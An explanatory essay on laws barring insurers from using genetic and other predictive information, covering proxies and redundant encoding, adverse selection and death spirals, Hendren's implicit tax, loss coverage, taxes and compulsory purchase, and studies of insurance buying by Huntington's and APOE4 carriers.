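# When powerful predictors should be forbidden from using information they can infer

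## What it means to forbid an inference

Insurers, lenders and employers make many of their decisions by predicting what a customer will claim, whether a borrower will repay or how an applicant will perform. They may mostly use whatever facts about the person help them predict, but some laws make exceptions. The European Union has barred insurers from pricing by sex since late 2012, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets American health insurers set prices only by age, family status, location and tobacco use, as Dionne and Rothschild note in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (2014). By the end of the 1990s, 48 American states already had laws against genetic discrimination in health insurance, according to *The law of genetic privacy*. Congress added the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008. An Australian ban on life insurers' use of genetic test results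 took effect on 8 October 2026, as Cueto reported in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026).

These laws differ from ordinary rules against prejudice because the forbidden fact does help predict the outcome. A woman with a harmful variant of a BRCA gene is more likely to develop breast or ovarian cancer, and an insurer could charge her more without bearing her any ill will. Lawyers call this "rational discrimination". Here, the *predictor* is whatever makes the estimate, whether an underwriter with a manual, a formula or a machine-learning model. The *banned attribute* is the fact that the decision-maker may not use, such as a genetic test result, sex or race. The *permitted data* are everything the decision-maker may still use.

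Supporters of banning insurers from using predictive genetic information give four main reasons. First, charging everyone the same price spreads the cost of inherited risk across all buyers instead of leaving it with the people who inherited that risk. Second, people who fear a higher premium may refuse a useful test. In a Monash University study cited in Law Society Journal's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers*, more than half of the participants who dropped out did so over worries about affordable insurance. Third, pricing on genetic findings could add to past injustice, a worry that *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples* records among peoples who already have poorer access to insurance. Fourth, people have a privacy interest in keeping facts about their bodies from companies, regardless of how the companies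 would use them.

Apart from privacy, these reasons concern what happens to people and have little to do with the decision-maker's motives. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) build their case on this in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They argue that the objection that a company does nothing wrong if it discriminates by accident applies to laws against animus, but not to laws against rational discrimination. If a law is meant to ensure that carriers of a gene variant can afford insurance, a surcharge that results by accident from an innocent-looking statistic defeats that purpose as thoroughly as a deliberate one.

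### Obtaining, holding, inferring and acting

A rule about a fact can forbid four different things, and a statute that forbids one of them may leave the others alone.

A rule can forbid *obtaining* the fact. GINA, for example, bars health insurers from asking a person to take a genetic test in order to set terms, which *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* lists separately from the ban on adjusting premiums. A rule can also forbid *holding* the fact, or limit the form in which a company holds it. American employers may collect genetic information through voluntary wellness programmes, but *Voluntary workplace genomic testing* notes that GINA lets them see it only in aggregate. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also works at this level by giving genetic data extra protection, but *Challenges and Legal Gaps of Genetic Profiling* points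 out that the regulation does not specifically address discrimination based on that data.

A ban on *acting* on information governs decisions such as setting a price, refusing cover or adding an exclusion clause. It can apply even when holding the information is legal. An insurer might lawfully have a test result on file, for example because a customer sent it in with a claim on another policy, and still have to set the price as if it did not have the result.

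Unlike the others, *inferring* needs no new data. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes how large pretrained models can let insurers use information they already hold in decisions that used to rely on a few structured variables. An insurer with pictures of its customers' houses can use such a model to tell sound roofs from bad ones without collecting anything new. How it uses that information is a separate choice. It could cut prices for houses with sound roofs, raise them for the others, or stop offering cover to some owners.

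Inferring facts about a roof is acceptable, but inferring a genotype is more awkward. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* (Yanes, Tiller and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of genetic discrimination that covers unequal treatment based on "real or assumed" genetic differences, so it includes guesses as well as laboratory results. But a guess can be hard to find. An auditor can search a company's files for a test result and compare the prices that different people pay. A pricing model, however, may calculate a premium directly from thousands of permitted items, without any intermediate step that labels someone "probably a carrier". *Reconstruction* therefore has to cover both a model's recovery of the banned attribute itself and its recovery of the attribute's predictive effect without an explicit guess about the attribute.

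### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 100,000 of cover. Of these, 100 carry a gene variant that gives them a 20% chance of a claim, and the other 900 have a 5% chance. Every claim is for the full amount, and the insurer has no overheads and makes no profit. (Real variants and real policies are messier, but these figures keep the sums easy.)

Actuaries call a policy's price fair if it equals the average claim the policy will produce. That is 20% of 100,000, or 20,000, for a carrier and 5,000 for a non-carrier. An insurer that can see who carries the variant will sort applicants into two *risk classes*, groups whose members it treats as equal risks, and charge everyone in a class that class's fair price. If a law forbids the insurer to use the variant, and nothing else distinguishes the applicants, it has one class and needs one price. It should expect 20 claims from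 carriers and 45 from non-carriers, for a total payout of 6.5 million, or 6,500 for each of the 1,000 buyers.

Charging people of different risk the same price is *pooling*. The word is also used more loosely for the way all insurance shares luck. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* describes this ordinary risk pool, in which the many who never claim pay for the few who do. This happens within each class even when the classes are charged separate prices. For example, the 855 non-carriers who never claim pay for the 45 who do. A common price adds a transfer between the classes. Each carrier pays 13,500 less than her fair price and each non-carrier pays 1,500 more, so a total of 1.35 million moves from non-carriers to carriers.

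That sum assumes that all 1,000 people buy the same amount of insurance. A carrier who knows her status can pay 6,500 for a policy that will pay out 20,000 on average, so she has good reason to buy more cover. A non-carrier who knows his status can see that the price is 30% above what is fair for him. He may still buy, since people dislike risk and will pay extra to avoid it, but he may buy less or nothing. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of people who privately know they are high risk to buy more insurance when everyone is charged the same price. When it happens, the average claim per policy rises above 6,500 and the insurer loses money until it raises the price.

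### Proxies and redundant encodings

Removing the banned attribute from the insurer's data may not remove the information it carries. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to BRCA testing. The model has no genetic data, but it detects that members claim more often, probably because people with a BRCA variant in the family are more likely to join.

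Membership in that group is a *proxy*, meaning a permitted item, or a combination of items, that predicts the outcome because it tracks the banned attribute. The statistical test for this is to put the banned attribute back into the model and see whether the suspected proxy still predicts anything. If the 100 carriers claim at 20% whether or not they belong to the group, and non-carriers claim at 5% whether or not they belong, then membership adds nothing once the genotype is in the model. All of its predictive power came from tracking the genotype.

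A variable can disadvantage Black applicants without being a proxy for race. Members of the same group are disproportionately Black, so the surcharge falls disproportionately on Black applicants. But if the insurer added race to the model, membership would predict claims just as well as before (Prince and Schwarcz assume here that income, access to health care and similar variables account for any racial gap in life expectancy). On their account, the insurer is therefore using membership as a proxy for genes but not for race, although its pricing harms both groups. A regulator who looked only at who pays more could not tell which trait membership was a proxy for.

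Some proxies for a banned attribute are obvious. Family history predicts disease partly because relatives share genes, yet life insurers may still consider it under the Australian ban, as Progress Educational Trust's *Australia's genetic discrimination ban* notes. GINA counts family history as genetic information, so its prohibition covers it. There is no obvious natural boundary between the banned attribute and the permitted data, so legislators have to decide where to draw it.

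Often, though, the data as a whole reveal the attribute even when no single item does. Computer scientists call this *redundant encoding*: the permitted data contain all or part of the banned attribute, so deleting the attribute itself does not remove the information. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list it among the ways a system can discriminate without ever testing for the attribute. In their example, deleting the fields for a man's sex and whom he is interested in from his Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, since an informal study had found that the preferences of his male friends were enough to predict it. Such an encoding can affect decisions even if nobody recognises it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, conclude that "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring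 protected attributes, is ineffective because of redundant encoding.

An attribute is redundantly encoded if it can be inferred from the permitted data, whereas an item in those data is a proxy for the attribute only if it predicts the outcome because of its link to the attribute. A customer's shopping history might encode her sex almost perfectly and still contain no proxy for it, if sex had no bearing on the claims the insurer wanted to predict.

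### Who knows the attribute

How much harm a ban does, and whom it protects, depends on who can tell carriers from non-carriers. The buyer may or may not know their own status, and the insurer may or may not be able to infer it, which gives four cases. Real markets mix these cases because some applicants have taken a test and others have not. The insurer's inference is also usually partial. Dionne and Rothschild model a partly informed insurer as one that can see which of two groups a person belongs to, one with a larger share of high-risk people than the other, but cannot see anyone's actual risk.

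In the first situation, nobody knows who is a carrier. As far as anyone can tell, each of the 1,000 people has the same 6.5% chance of a claim, and the price is 6,500 with or without a ban. The ban matters when people decide whether to take a test. If insurers may price on the result, someone who takes the test gives up a certain price of 6,500 for a one-in-ten chance of paying 20,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of paying 5,000, which also averages 6,500. Someone who dislikes risk therefore has a reason to stay ignorant, as Dionne and Rothschild point out, and would welcome a rule that removed the gamble. They set aside the possibility that the result would guide treatment; where it would, skipping the test also harms health. The ban thus affects people's willingness to be tested, and it protects them against the financial risk of turning out to be a carrier, which only a common price can do.

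If applicants take the test and keep the results private, and the insurer cannot guess them, we have the textbook setting for adverse selection. The open questions are whether enough of the 900 will keep paying 6,500 for cover worth 5,000 to them, and how much cover the 100 will buy. An insurer that could find out the results but obeys a ban on using them is in the same position, because it cannot use them to set prices either.

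The reverse case, in which the insurer can infer what the buyer does not know, is newer to economic theory. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models a buyer who knows his own habits and an insurer who alone knows how strongly such habits are associated with a hidden bodily vulnerability. Nobody observes the vulnerability itself, so the insurer's advantage is purely statistical. The usual economic objection to a ban is much weaker here because the buyer has no secret to exploit. Without a ban, however, a carrier of a high-risk genotype may pay extra for a fact that she has never learned and cannot dispute. She may also learn it from the price. If an insurer prices openly on genotype and quotes her 20,000, she has in effect received a test result that she did not ask for. The model includes this leak. Finely tailored contracts reveal part of what the insurer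 knows, so the insurer has to weigh the gain from tailoring against the loss of its advantage.

In the remaining case, the buyer knows the attribute and the insurer can infer it. Without a ban, both sides know, and carriers pay 20,000. If the insurer obeys a ban, the law creates the one-sided knowledge that starts adverse selection. If the insurer's model instead reconstructs the attribute from permitted data, prices drift back towards 5,000 and 20,000, and buyers gain less from what they know. The ban can therefore fail in two ways, and reducing one failure worsens the other. Better reconstruction protects the insurer from knowing buyers by taking away the discount that the ban was meant to give carriers.

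## How a ban shares risk, and how private knowledge undoes the sharing

A common price benefits even people who will turn out to be low risk, as long as they do not know it yet. It spares them the gamble of a test that could change their price from 6,500 to either 20,000 or 5,000. Suppose each of the thousand applicants has an income of 50,000 and will buy full cover at any price. Under a ban, each has 43,500 left after paying. If insurers may price on the test and everyone takes it, each has a 10% chance of being left with 30,000 and a 90% chance of being left with 45,000.

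Economists represent dislike of risk with a utility function, which converts money into satisfaction so that each extra unit of money adds a little less than the one before. They often use the natural logarithm. The average logarithm in the gamble is 0.1 × ln 30,000 + 0.9 × ln 45,000, or about 10.674, which is the logarithm of roughly 43,210. The gamble is therefore as good as a certain 43,210, and the common price is worth about 290 more per person. The gain is larger for more cautious people, reaching about 1,070 if relative risk aversion is 3 (the logarithm corresponds to 1).

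The 290 is separate from the 1.35 million that the common price moves from non-carriers to carriers. Before the test, nobody knows whether they will pay or receive that transfer, and its expected value is zero for each person. The common price benefits them by removing the uncertainty about what price they will face.

Hirshleifer (1971) made this point more generally in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. He asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell all its members at once which future state would occur, and answered "NONE". People can share a risk only while they are uncertain about it. Once everyone knows whose house will burn, nobody will insure that house at an ordinary price, and the news has not made the community richer. Economists call this loss of insurance through early information the Hirshleifer effect. It applies only partly to genetics, because a test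 result that guides treatment creates value.

In principle, people could buy this protection for themselves. Dionne and Rothschild mention a proposal by Tabarrok (1994) for insurance against the test result, bought before taking the test. Other economists have suggested policies that guarantee renewal at a price unaffected by later bad news. Such contracts work less well when buyers can drop them after good news, or when young people cannot afford to pay ahead for protection they may need decades later. A ban protects everyone, including people who would never have thought of buying the insurance.

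However, the argument depends on whether we ask before or after people learn their carrier status. A woman of 30 who already knows she is a non-carrier has no uncertainty left to insure against, so the ban simply costs her 1,500. A supporter of the ban can tell her that she would have agreed to it before she knew, or that carriers deserve the help. Both may be good reasons for the ban, but neither makes her better off now.

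### The gain and the cost in one market

Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, quantified both sides of the problem for health insurance. They used three years of plan choices and medical claims from one large American company to estimate how its employees varied in health risk and dislike of risk. They then simulated a market in which everyone had to buy either a generous plan covering about 90% of medical costs or a basic plan covering about 60%.

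When the simulated insurers could not price on health, the generous plan attracted the sicker employees, its price rose, and its healthier members moved to the basic plan. This repeated until everyone was in the basic plan. Handel and colleagues calculated that a person with a steady income would pay $619 a year to have the generous plan instead, priced at its average cost for the whole population. That amount, the cost of adverse selection in their market, is about a tenth of average medical spending.

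They then let the insurers charge a different price to each quarter of the population, ranked by health. More people bought the generous plan, but a 25-year-old looking ahead to age 65 now faced the risk of falling into a less healthy quarter and paying more, which economists call reclassification risk. A person of median risk aversion and steady income would pay $3,082 every year to have the ban back. That is about five times the $619, even after allowing for the better cover that people buy when insurers can price on health.

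The gain from the ban shrinks if earnings rise with age and people cannot borrow, because health-based pricing makes insurance cheaper in youth, when money is short. That advantage disappears if insurers may also price on age. A bigger difference from the genetic case is that health changes over a lifetime, while a genotype does not. A 25-year-old who has her test result already knows whether she has the genetic risk. The baseline simulation also did not let anyone drop out of insurance altogether, whereas people can refuse to buy life insurance.

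A ban also gives people a financial reason to find out whether they are carriers. A buyer can take the test privately, then buy full cover if she is a carrier and less if she is not. In Dionne and Rothschild's model, a result that only the buyer can see never has negative value to her, apart from the cost of the test. If tests are cheap, people take them and lose the shared ignorance that made the common price attractive to everyone.

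### When the low risks leave

George Akerlof described what can happen next in a 1970 paper on used cars, where sellers know more than buyers, though in insurance the buyers know more. Suppose every non-carrier knows his status and will pay at most 6,200 for the policy, which is more than the 5,000 his cover costs to provide but less than the common price of 6,500. All 900 non-carriers leave, and the 100 carriers who remain will make 20 claims, so the price rises to 20,000.

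The carriers now pay exactly what they would have paid without the ban. The non-carriers, who could have bought cover for 5,000 without it, now have none. Each of them valued cover at 1,200 more than it cost, so together they lose 1.08 million, and nobody else gains that money. If they had been willing to pay slightly more, 6,600 instead of 6,200, they would all have stayed and the ban would have worked as its supporters intend.

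The pool collapses in one step because the non-carriers are all alike. If they differ in how much they will pay, it can shrink in stages, which economists call a death spiral. Suppose 300 of them would pay up to 6,200, another 300 up to 7,000 and the last 300 up to 8,000. At a price of 6,500, the first 300 leave. The remaining 700 people expect 50 claims, so the price must rise to about 7,140, and the next 300 leave. The remaining 400 expect 35 claims, so the price must rise to 8,750, and the last non-carriers leave too. If those last 300 had been willing to pay 9,000, the spiral would have stopped at 8,750 with 400 people still insured, and adverse selection would have raised the price without destroying the pool.

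### Sorting buyers by how much they buy

An insurer that may not ask about genotype can still learn something about it from the policies people choose. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 how competing insurers could do this by varying the amount of cover as well as the price. The insurer complies with the ban by offering every applicant the same two policies. One gives full cover for 20,000, and the other gives a small amount of cover at the non-carriers' fair rate of 5 per 100. The second policy must be small enough that carriers prefer to pay for full cover.

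Suppose each person has logarithmic utility and wealth of 150,000, so that an uninsured loss of 100,000 leaves something to live on. A carrier prefers full cover at 20,000 as long as the cheap policy covers less than about 27,000. Non-carriers therefore pay about 1,370 for 27,000 of cover and bear the other 73,000 of a loss themselves. Carriers get no discount from the ban, and non-carriers lose most of the cover they would have bought.

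This outcome is stable only if there are enough carriers, as there are with 200 among the thousand. With only 100, a rival could offer everyone about 65,000 of cover at the pooled rate of 6.5 per 100, and both groups would prefer that. The shared policy would not last either, because another company could then attract the non-carriers with slightly less cover at a lower rate. Rothschild and Stiglitz's model has no stable outcome in such cases.

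Later economists changed the assumptions about how rival insurers react. In the version that Dionne and Rothschild mostly use, insurers may sell full cover to high-risk carriers at a loss and recover the money from low-risk non-carriers. Non-carriers accept this because carriers with a better policy of their own are less tempted by the cheaper one, so insurers can offer more cover in the cheaper policy. In this version, a ban does help carriers when they are few enough, although non-carriers still end up with less than full cover.

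It is unclear how often insurers sort buyers this way. Chatterjee, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *When is utilitarian welfare higher under insurance risk pooling?*, point out that the method cannot work in markets such as life insurance, where a customer may hold policies from several companies. In the example, a carrier could buy a small policy from each of four insurers and have more than full cover for about 5,500. They add that most textbooks on actuarial pricing never mention the idea, and explain deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) as a way to discourage carelessness and avoid the expense of small claims.

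Customers have more choice over their level of cover in health insurance, and the evidence there fits a shift to less generous cover better than a market collapse. Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), cited by Dionne and Rothschild, studied New York's rule against pricing individual and small-group health insurance by risk. They found no significant fall in the share of people with insurance, but a significant shift towards less generous policies. This is close to the result of Handel and colleagues' simulation, in which everybody stayed insured but ended up in the basic plan.

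### How much private knowledge a market can bear

Whether a pool survives depends on how much extra its low-risk members must pay and how much extra they are willing to pay. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, found a way to measure the extra they must pay. He was trying to explain a different problem, why insurers often reject sick applicants outright instead of quoting them a high price, which regulation generally allowed in the markets he studied. The four largest American health insurers rejected about one in seven applications for individual policies between 2007 and 2009.

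Hendren's answer is that sick applicants have too much private knowledge about their own risk. An insurer can see that a woman has had a stroke, but it cannot easily tell whether her children will look after her or whether she will keep up her physiotherapy, and both affect her chance of entering a nursing home. If it quotes a price that matches the average stroke patient's risk, the patients who expect to need a nursing home will accept and the others will decline. If it raises the price, those who still accept will be even riskier on average.

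His measure, the *implicit tax*, is how much more than their own fair price buyers must pay if everyone at their risk or above buys with them. For a buyer whose chance of a loss is r, it is

t(r) = [E / (1 − E)] / [r / (1 − r)] − 1,

where E is the average risk of everyone at r or above. The formula uses odds instead of plain probabilities. Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024), in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, explain this with a contract that pays 1 if the loss happens and collects a premium only if it does not. To break even on a buyer of risk r, the insurer must collect r/(1 − r).

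A non-carrier in the example has a 5% risk, so his fair premium for such a contract is 0.05/0.95, or 5.26 per 100. If carriers buy alongside him, the average risk is 6.5% and the premium is 0.065/0.935, or 6.95 per 100. He pays 32% more than his fair price, which is an implicit tax. (The ordinary markup, 6,500 over 5,000, is 30%; the two measures are close when risks are small.) With 200 carriers instead of 100, the average risk would be 8% and the implicit tax would be 65%.

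A carrier's implicit tax is zero because nobody in the example is riskier than she is, so she can still buy cover at 20,000 after everyone else has left. In a real market, there may always be someone riskier. Hendren proved that the market shuts completely if every buyer's implicit tax is higher than she is willing to pay. Offering a menu of different policies does not help, because any policy that attracts one buyer also attracts everyone riskier. For instance, if risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, no insurance could exist unless somebody were willing to pay an implicit tax of at least 100%.

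To estimate the tax in real markets, Hendren used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans to guess their chances of events such as entering a nursing home. He compared the guesses with what later happened, allowing for bias, noise and the habit of answering 0, 50 or 100%. He did this separately for people insurers would accept and people they would reject under their underwriting guidelines. For each group he reported the smallest tax facing anyone in the lower 80% of the risk distribution.

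Among people insurers accept, the estimates were 16% for long-term care insurance, 7% for disability insurance and 35% for life insurance. Among those they reject, they were 83%, 66% and 43%. Later studies, including Azevedo and colleagues' study of genetic prediction, use these ranges as benchmarks, with 7–35% for markets that work and 43–83% for markets that have failed. The pool with 100 carriers is near the top of the working range, and the pool with 200 is well inside the failed range.

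The benchmarks are plausible compared with what people seem willing to pay. Hendren calculated that a person with relative risk aversion of 3, facing a loss that would cut her consumption by 10%, would accept a tax of about 37%. Another of his results supports the explanation. Long-term care insurers refuse everyone over 80, however healthy, and Hendren found that the guesses of people with no disqualifying illness began to predict nursing-home entry at around that age.

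The gap between 35% and 43% is an imprecise boundary, though, because both figures come from life insurance, where the difference between accepted and rejected applicants was not statistically significant. None of the estimates for accepted applicants was statistically distinguishable from zero. An implicit tax of 10% from a genetic ban would be little cause for alarm and one of 80% would be great cause for alarm, but the benchmarks are too imprecise to judge a tax of 40%.

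### Counting insured losses instead of insured people

Thomas (2008), in *Loss Coverage as a Public Policy Objective for Risk Classification Schemes*, disagrees with the arguments so far, which treat low-risk people leaving the insurance pool as the main harm. He argues that if the purpose of insurance is to compensate losses, policymakers should look at *loss coverage*, the share of the population's total expected losses that is insured. By this measure, some adverse selection can be good because it shifts cover towards the people most likely to need it.

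The thousand applicants are expected to make 65 claims, 20 from carriers and 45 from non-carriers. Suppose half of each group buys insurance when everyone pays their own fair price. A ban then brings in more carriers and drives out some non-carriers. The table shows what happens if 90% of carriers buy under the ban and either 40% or 25% of non-carriers do.

| | Carriers insured | Non-carriers insured | Total insured | Break-even price | Expected claims covered, of 65 |
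|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own fair prices | 50 | 450 | 500 | 20,000 and 5,000 | 32.5 |
| Ban, 40% of non-carriers buy | 90 | 360 | 450 | 8,000 | 36 |
| Ban, 25% of non-carriers buy | 90 | 225 | 315 | about 9,290 | about 29 |

In the middle row, the ban has the usual symptoms of adverse selection. Fewer people have insurance, and the price is well above the 6,500 that would apply if everyone bought. Yet insurance pays for more of the losses than before the ban. In the last row, so many non-carriers have stopped buying that the ban does harm even on Thomas's measure. If 90% of carriers buy, the ban does harm on that measure when fewer than about 32% of non-carriers buy.

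The two rows have different outcomes because of price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The non-carriers' elasticity is about 0.5 in the middle row and about 1.1 in the last one. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if elasticity is the same for high and low risks, and the same at every price, a common price gives higher welfare than separate fair prices exactly when elasticity is below 1. They define welfare as the expected satisfaction of someone who does not know which member of the population they will be, so it includes the gain described at the start of this section. They read earlier empirical studies as suggesting that elasticities may often be below 1, but they call this evidence limited, and it provides little information about how elasticity differs between high and low risks. They also assume that premiums are small compared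 with the buyer's wealth, which rules out much health insurance and life insurance at older ages.

An economist might object that loss coverage is the wrong standard because it ignores what people pay. It also gives no weight to the 90 non-carriers in the middle row who would have bought cover at 5,000 and now go without, beyond the 4.5 claims they were expected to make. Thomas replies in *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* that loss coverage, unlike utility, can be measured. *Insurance loss coverage and social welfare* shows that the two standards agree in the simple case where demand has a constant elasticity. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that they may disagree when demand takes other forms.

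The table also assumes that all buyers take policies of the same size. If carriers each bought 300,000 of cover against a loss of 100,000, their extra claims would raise the price for everyone without compensating any more of the original losses. Thomas's case is therefore strongest where insurers or regulators limit the size of policies sold at the common price.

### Taxes, transfers and compulsory purchase

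Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow argued in 1986 that a government that wants to help high-risk people should let insurers use the information and redistribute money through taxes, rather than impose a ban. Their reason was that a ban redistributes money by hiding information from insurers, which makes coverage worse.

The separating contracts show how this can leave everyone better off. Under the ban, a non-carrier with wealth of 150,000 and 27,000 of cover is as well off as if he had 143,730 for certain. If the insurer may use his test result, it will sell him full cover for 5,000, leaving him 145,000. The government can tax that policy 1,000 and still leave him about 270 better off than under the ban. Taxing 900 non-carriers this way raises 900,000, enough to cut each carrier's price from 20,000 to 11,000.

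Crocker and Snow reached this conclusion for cases where it costs insurers nothing to sort their customers. In *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011), Casey Rothschild, Dionne's co-author, extended it to cases where sorting is costly. He also proposed a simpler scheme that does not need a separate tax for each group. The government makes everyone buy a basic amount of cover at a common price and lets insurers price the rest as they like. If the basic amount were 30,000, everybody would pay 1,950 for it. Carriers would then pay 14,000 to insure the other 70,000, and non-carriers would pay 3,500. Compared with fair prices for the whole policy, each carrier saves 4,050 and each non-carrier pays 450 more, and everyone can have full cover.

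The reply is mostly practical. To replace a ban without hurting anyone, a government has to know how large a subsidy the ban provides. Dionne and Rothschild urge "extreme caution" where the technology for classifying people is changing fast, as in genetics, and conclude that in perhaps most settings there is no clear practical alternative to a ban. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that governments invariably choose bans because bans are easier to enact and administer. A tax that depends on genotype would also require someone to record each customer's genotype, which would defeat the privacy reason for a ban.

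Crocker and Snow's argument also compares a ban with pricing freedom plus a transfer, so it doesn't support repealing a ban without making the transfer. Carriers who were getting a discount under the ban would then lose it.

Compulsory purchase deals with the problem more directly. If all 1,000 people must buy 100,000 of cover, the non-carriers cannot leave, the price stays at 6,500, and insurance covers all 65 expected claims. The ban then only redistributes money, so its opponents have to object to the redistribution. Actuaries Digital's *Loss Coverage* cites Britain's compulsory liability insurance for drivers and employers as a rule meant to ensure that insurance covers every loss.

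A rule that requires people to buy insurance also has to fix the amount of cover. In Handel and colleagues' simulation, everyone had to have a plan, and adverse selection still pushed them all into the basic one. The penalty for not buying also has to be large enough to keep healthy people insured. The Affordable Care Act originally combined its limits on pricing with a fine for going uninsured, but Feldstein (2013), cited by Dionne and Rothschild, argues that the fine was too small to do this.

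Employers can share risk in a similar way without a law by subsidising a group policy, so that even low-risk staff find it worth having. Hendren reports that more than 30% of American workers outside government had disability insurance through a group, while only 3% had an individual policy. He suggests that private information may be less of a problem for group policies than for individual ones.

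But compulsion makes people buy insurance they may not want. Nearly everyone needs medical care at some point, so a duty to hold health insurance is easy to defend. A single person with no dependants may have no use for life insurance at any price, and a law that made her buy 100,000 of it would leave her worse off. Life insurance is therefore usually voluntary, so a ban on life insurers using genetic information has to rely on non-carriers choosing to stay insured.

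## How people who know their genetic risk buy insurance

When everyone pays the same price, insurance is a bargain for people who know they carry a high-risk gene. But they may not realise this, may not have the money, or may not think about insurance at all after a bad test result. A few studies have looked at what they do.

### Huntington's disease

The clearest evidence comes from Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. Patients need more and more care and die about 20 years after the first symptoms. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant that causes it. Since 1993 a test has identified carriers with certainty, and every carrier will become ill unless they die of something else first.

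Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic adverse selection*, found that carriers were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance, which pays for a nursing home or help at home. They used a study that followed about 1,000 Americans and Canadians with an affected parent or other close relative. None had symptoms or had taken the test when they joined, but about a tenth later took it outside the study. The ownership rates below are from the 2009 working-paper version. The last three rows count some people several times because the researchers interviewed them about every nine months.

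| Group | Own long-term care insurance | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| General population, aged 65 or under | 9.9% | 5,980 |
| At risk of Huntington's, untested | 24.8% | 2,436 |
| Tested, carriers | 49.2% | 71 |
| Tested, non-carriers | 18.8% | 32 |

Insurers in this market behaved much as if they were under a ban. They asked applicants whether a doctor had diagnosed them with Huntington's, but not about genetic tests or a parent's illness. According to the working paper's estimates, a typical buyer gets back 82 cents in benefits for each dollar of premium, while a known carrier gets back almost $4. Surprisingly, given that return, only half of the carriers had a policy. Some may have expected Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money, to pay for their care, and others may have assumed that an insurer would refuse them, but the data could not show which explanation was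 right.

The "five times" figure compares carriers with the general population. A better comparison is with people who took the same test and learned they did not have the variant, because chance alone decides which children inherit it. Carriers were 2.6 times as likely as this group to own a policy. The gap of about 30 percentage points remained after adjustment for age, income and education, but its p-value was 0.06, meaning that a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time if the test result made no difference. The researchers also had to infer the test results from later symptoms and from people's own estimates of their risk, which they could do for only 67 of the 91 people tested. The timing does support their interpretation, because ownership did not rise significantly before the test and afterwards rose sharply only among carriers.

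Even so, Huntington's carriers barely affect the price other people pay, because only about one person in 10,000 carries the variant. If every carrier knew their status and half of them bought policies, total claims would rise by roughly 0.2%, based on the working paper's figures. In a model by Oster and colleagues, a single insurer charging one price stopped serving low-risk buyers once about 2.5% of the population knew they were almost certain to need care, or 5% under another assumption about demand. They estimated that tests available in 2009 could identify about 0.1% of the population as having such a risk. The model assumes that people with other serious variants would buy insurance as Huntington's families do.

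### The Alzheimer's variant

APOE4, a variant of the APOE gene, is far more common, but it is a much weaker predictor of disease. One copy raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease two- to threefold, and two copies raise it about fifteenfold. Many carriers never develop the disease.

In a set of trials called REVEAL, researchers offered relatives of Alzheimer's patients an APOE test and later asked them about their insurance. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) analysed 148 people from the first trial, which withheld the result from a randomly chosen group. Within a year, eight of the 48 people who learned that they were carriers (almost 17%) had changed their long-term care cover, compared with one of the 54 who learned that they were not carriers (about 2%) and two of the 46 who were not told their result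 (4%).

These eleven people are the source of the often quoted claim that carriers were 5.76 times as likely to change their cover, but the figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Zick and colleagues compared the odds for carriers with the odds for people who learned nothing, after adjusting for age, education and other differences. The unadjusted percentages differ by a factor of about four. The p-value was 0.051, and after re-estimating the result on repeated resamples of the data, they called it "only suggestive".

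The second trial gave everyone their result. Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance*, report that 23.7% of APOE4 carriers had increased their long-term care cover or planned to, against 8.7% of people with the most common genotype. The odds ratio was 2.31 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 4.81), so the data fit anything from a very small effect to a large one. Among people with a variant that lowers the risk of Alzheimer's, 14.9% also reported a change or a plan to make one, though the difference from the 8.7% could easily be chance in groups of this size.

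Taylor and colleagues counted plans together with purchases, which probably makes the response look larger than it was, because someone who plans to buy a policy may find the premium too high or fail the insurer's health checks. The first trial recorded plans and purchases separately. After adjustment, its carriers were no more likely to be *thinking* about changing their long-term care cover than people who had learned nothing about their genetic risk.

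The volunteers were also unusual. They had seen a relative develop dementia, and about 20% of those in the first trial already had long-term care insurance, at a time when fewer than 10% of Americans over 50 did. Most people would probably react less strongly. But the trial followed people for only one year, so it may have missed later purchases. Zick and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in life insurance, but this is only weak evidence for the same reason. They mention two earlier studies of life insurance purchases by women with a harmful BRCA1 variant, which had mixed results.

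An insurer's loss depends on how many extra people buy and how much riskier they are. Taylor and colleagues followed 1,999 older people in North Carolina and estimated that 12.7% of APOE4 carriers would enter a nursing home, against 10.1% of people with the most common genotype. If everyone in that sample knew their genotype, and carriers were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to hold a policy (the ratio of 23.7% to 8.7%), the share of policyholders entering a nursing home would rise from about 10.6% to 11.3%. Claims would rise by about 7%, or by more if carriers stayed longer, which is likely because Alzheimer's produces the longest and most expensive claims.

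Oster and colleagues cite several studies that found little or no correlation between owning long-term care insurance and later needing the care. Cautious people tend to buy more insurance, and their purchases seem to have offset those of people who expected to need care. More genetic testing could upset that balance, because buyers would know more about their risk without being any more cautious.

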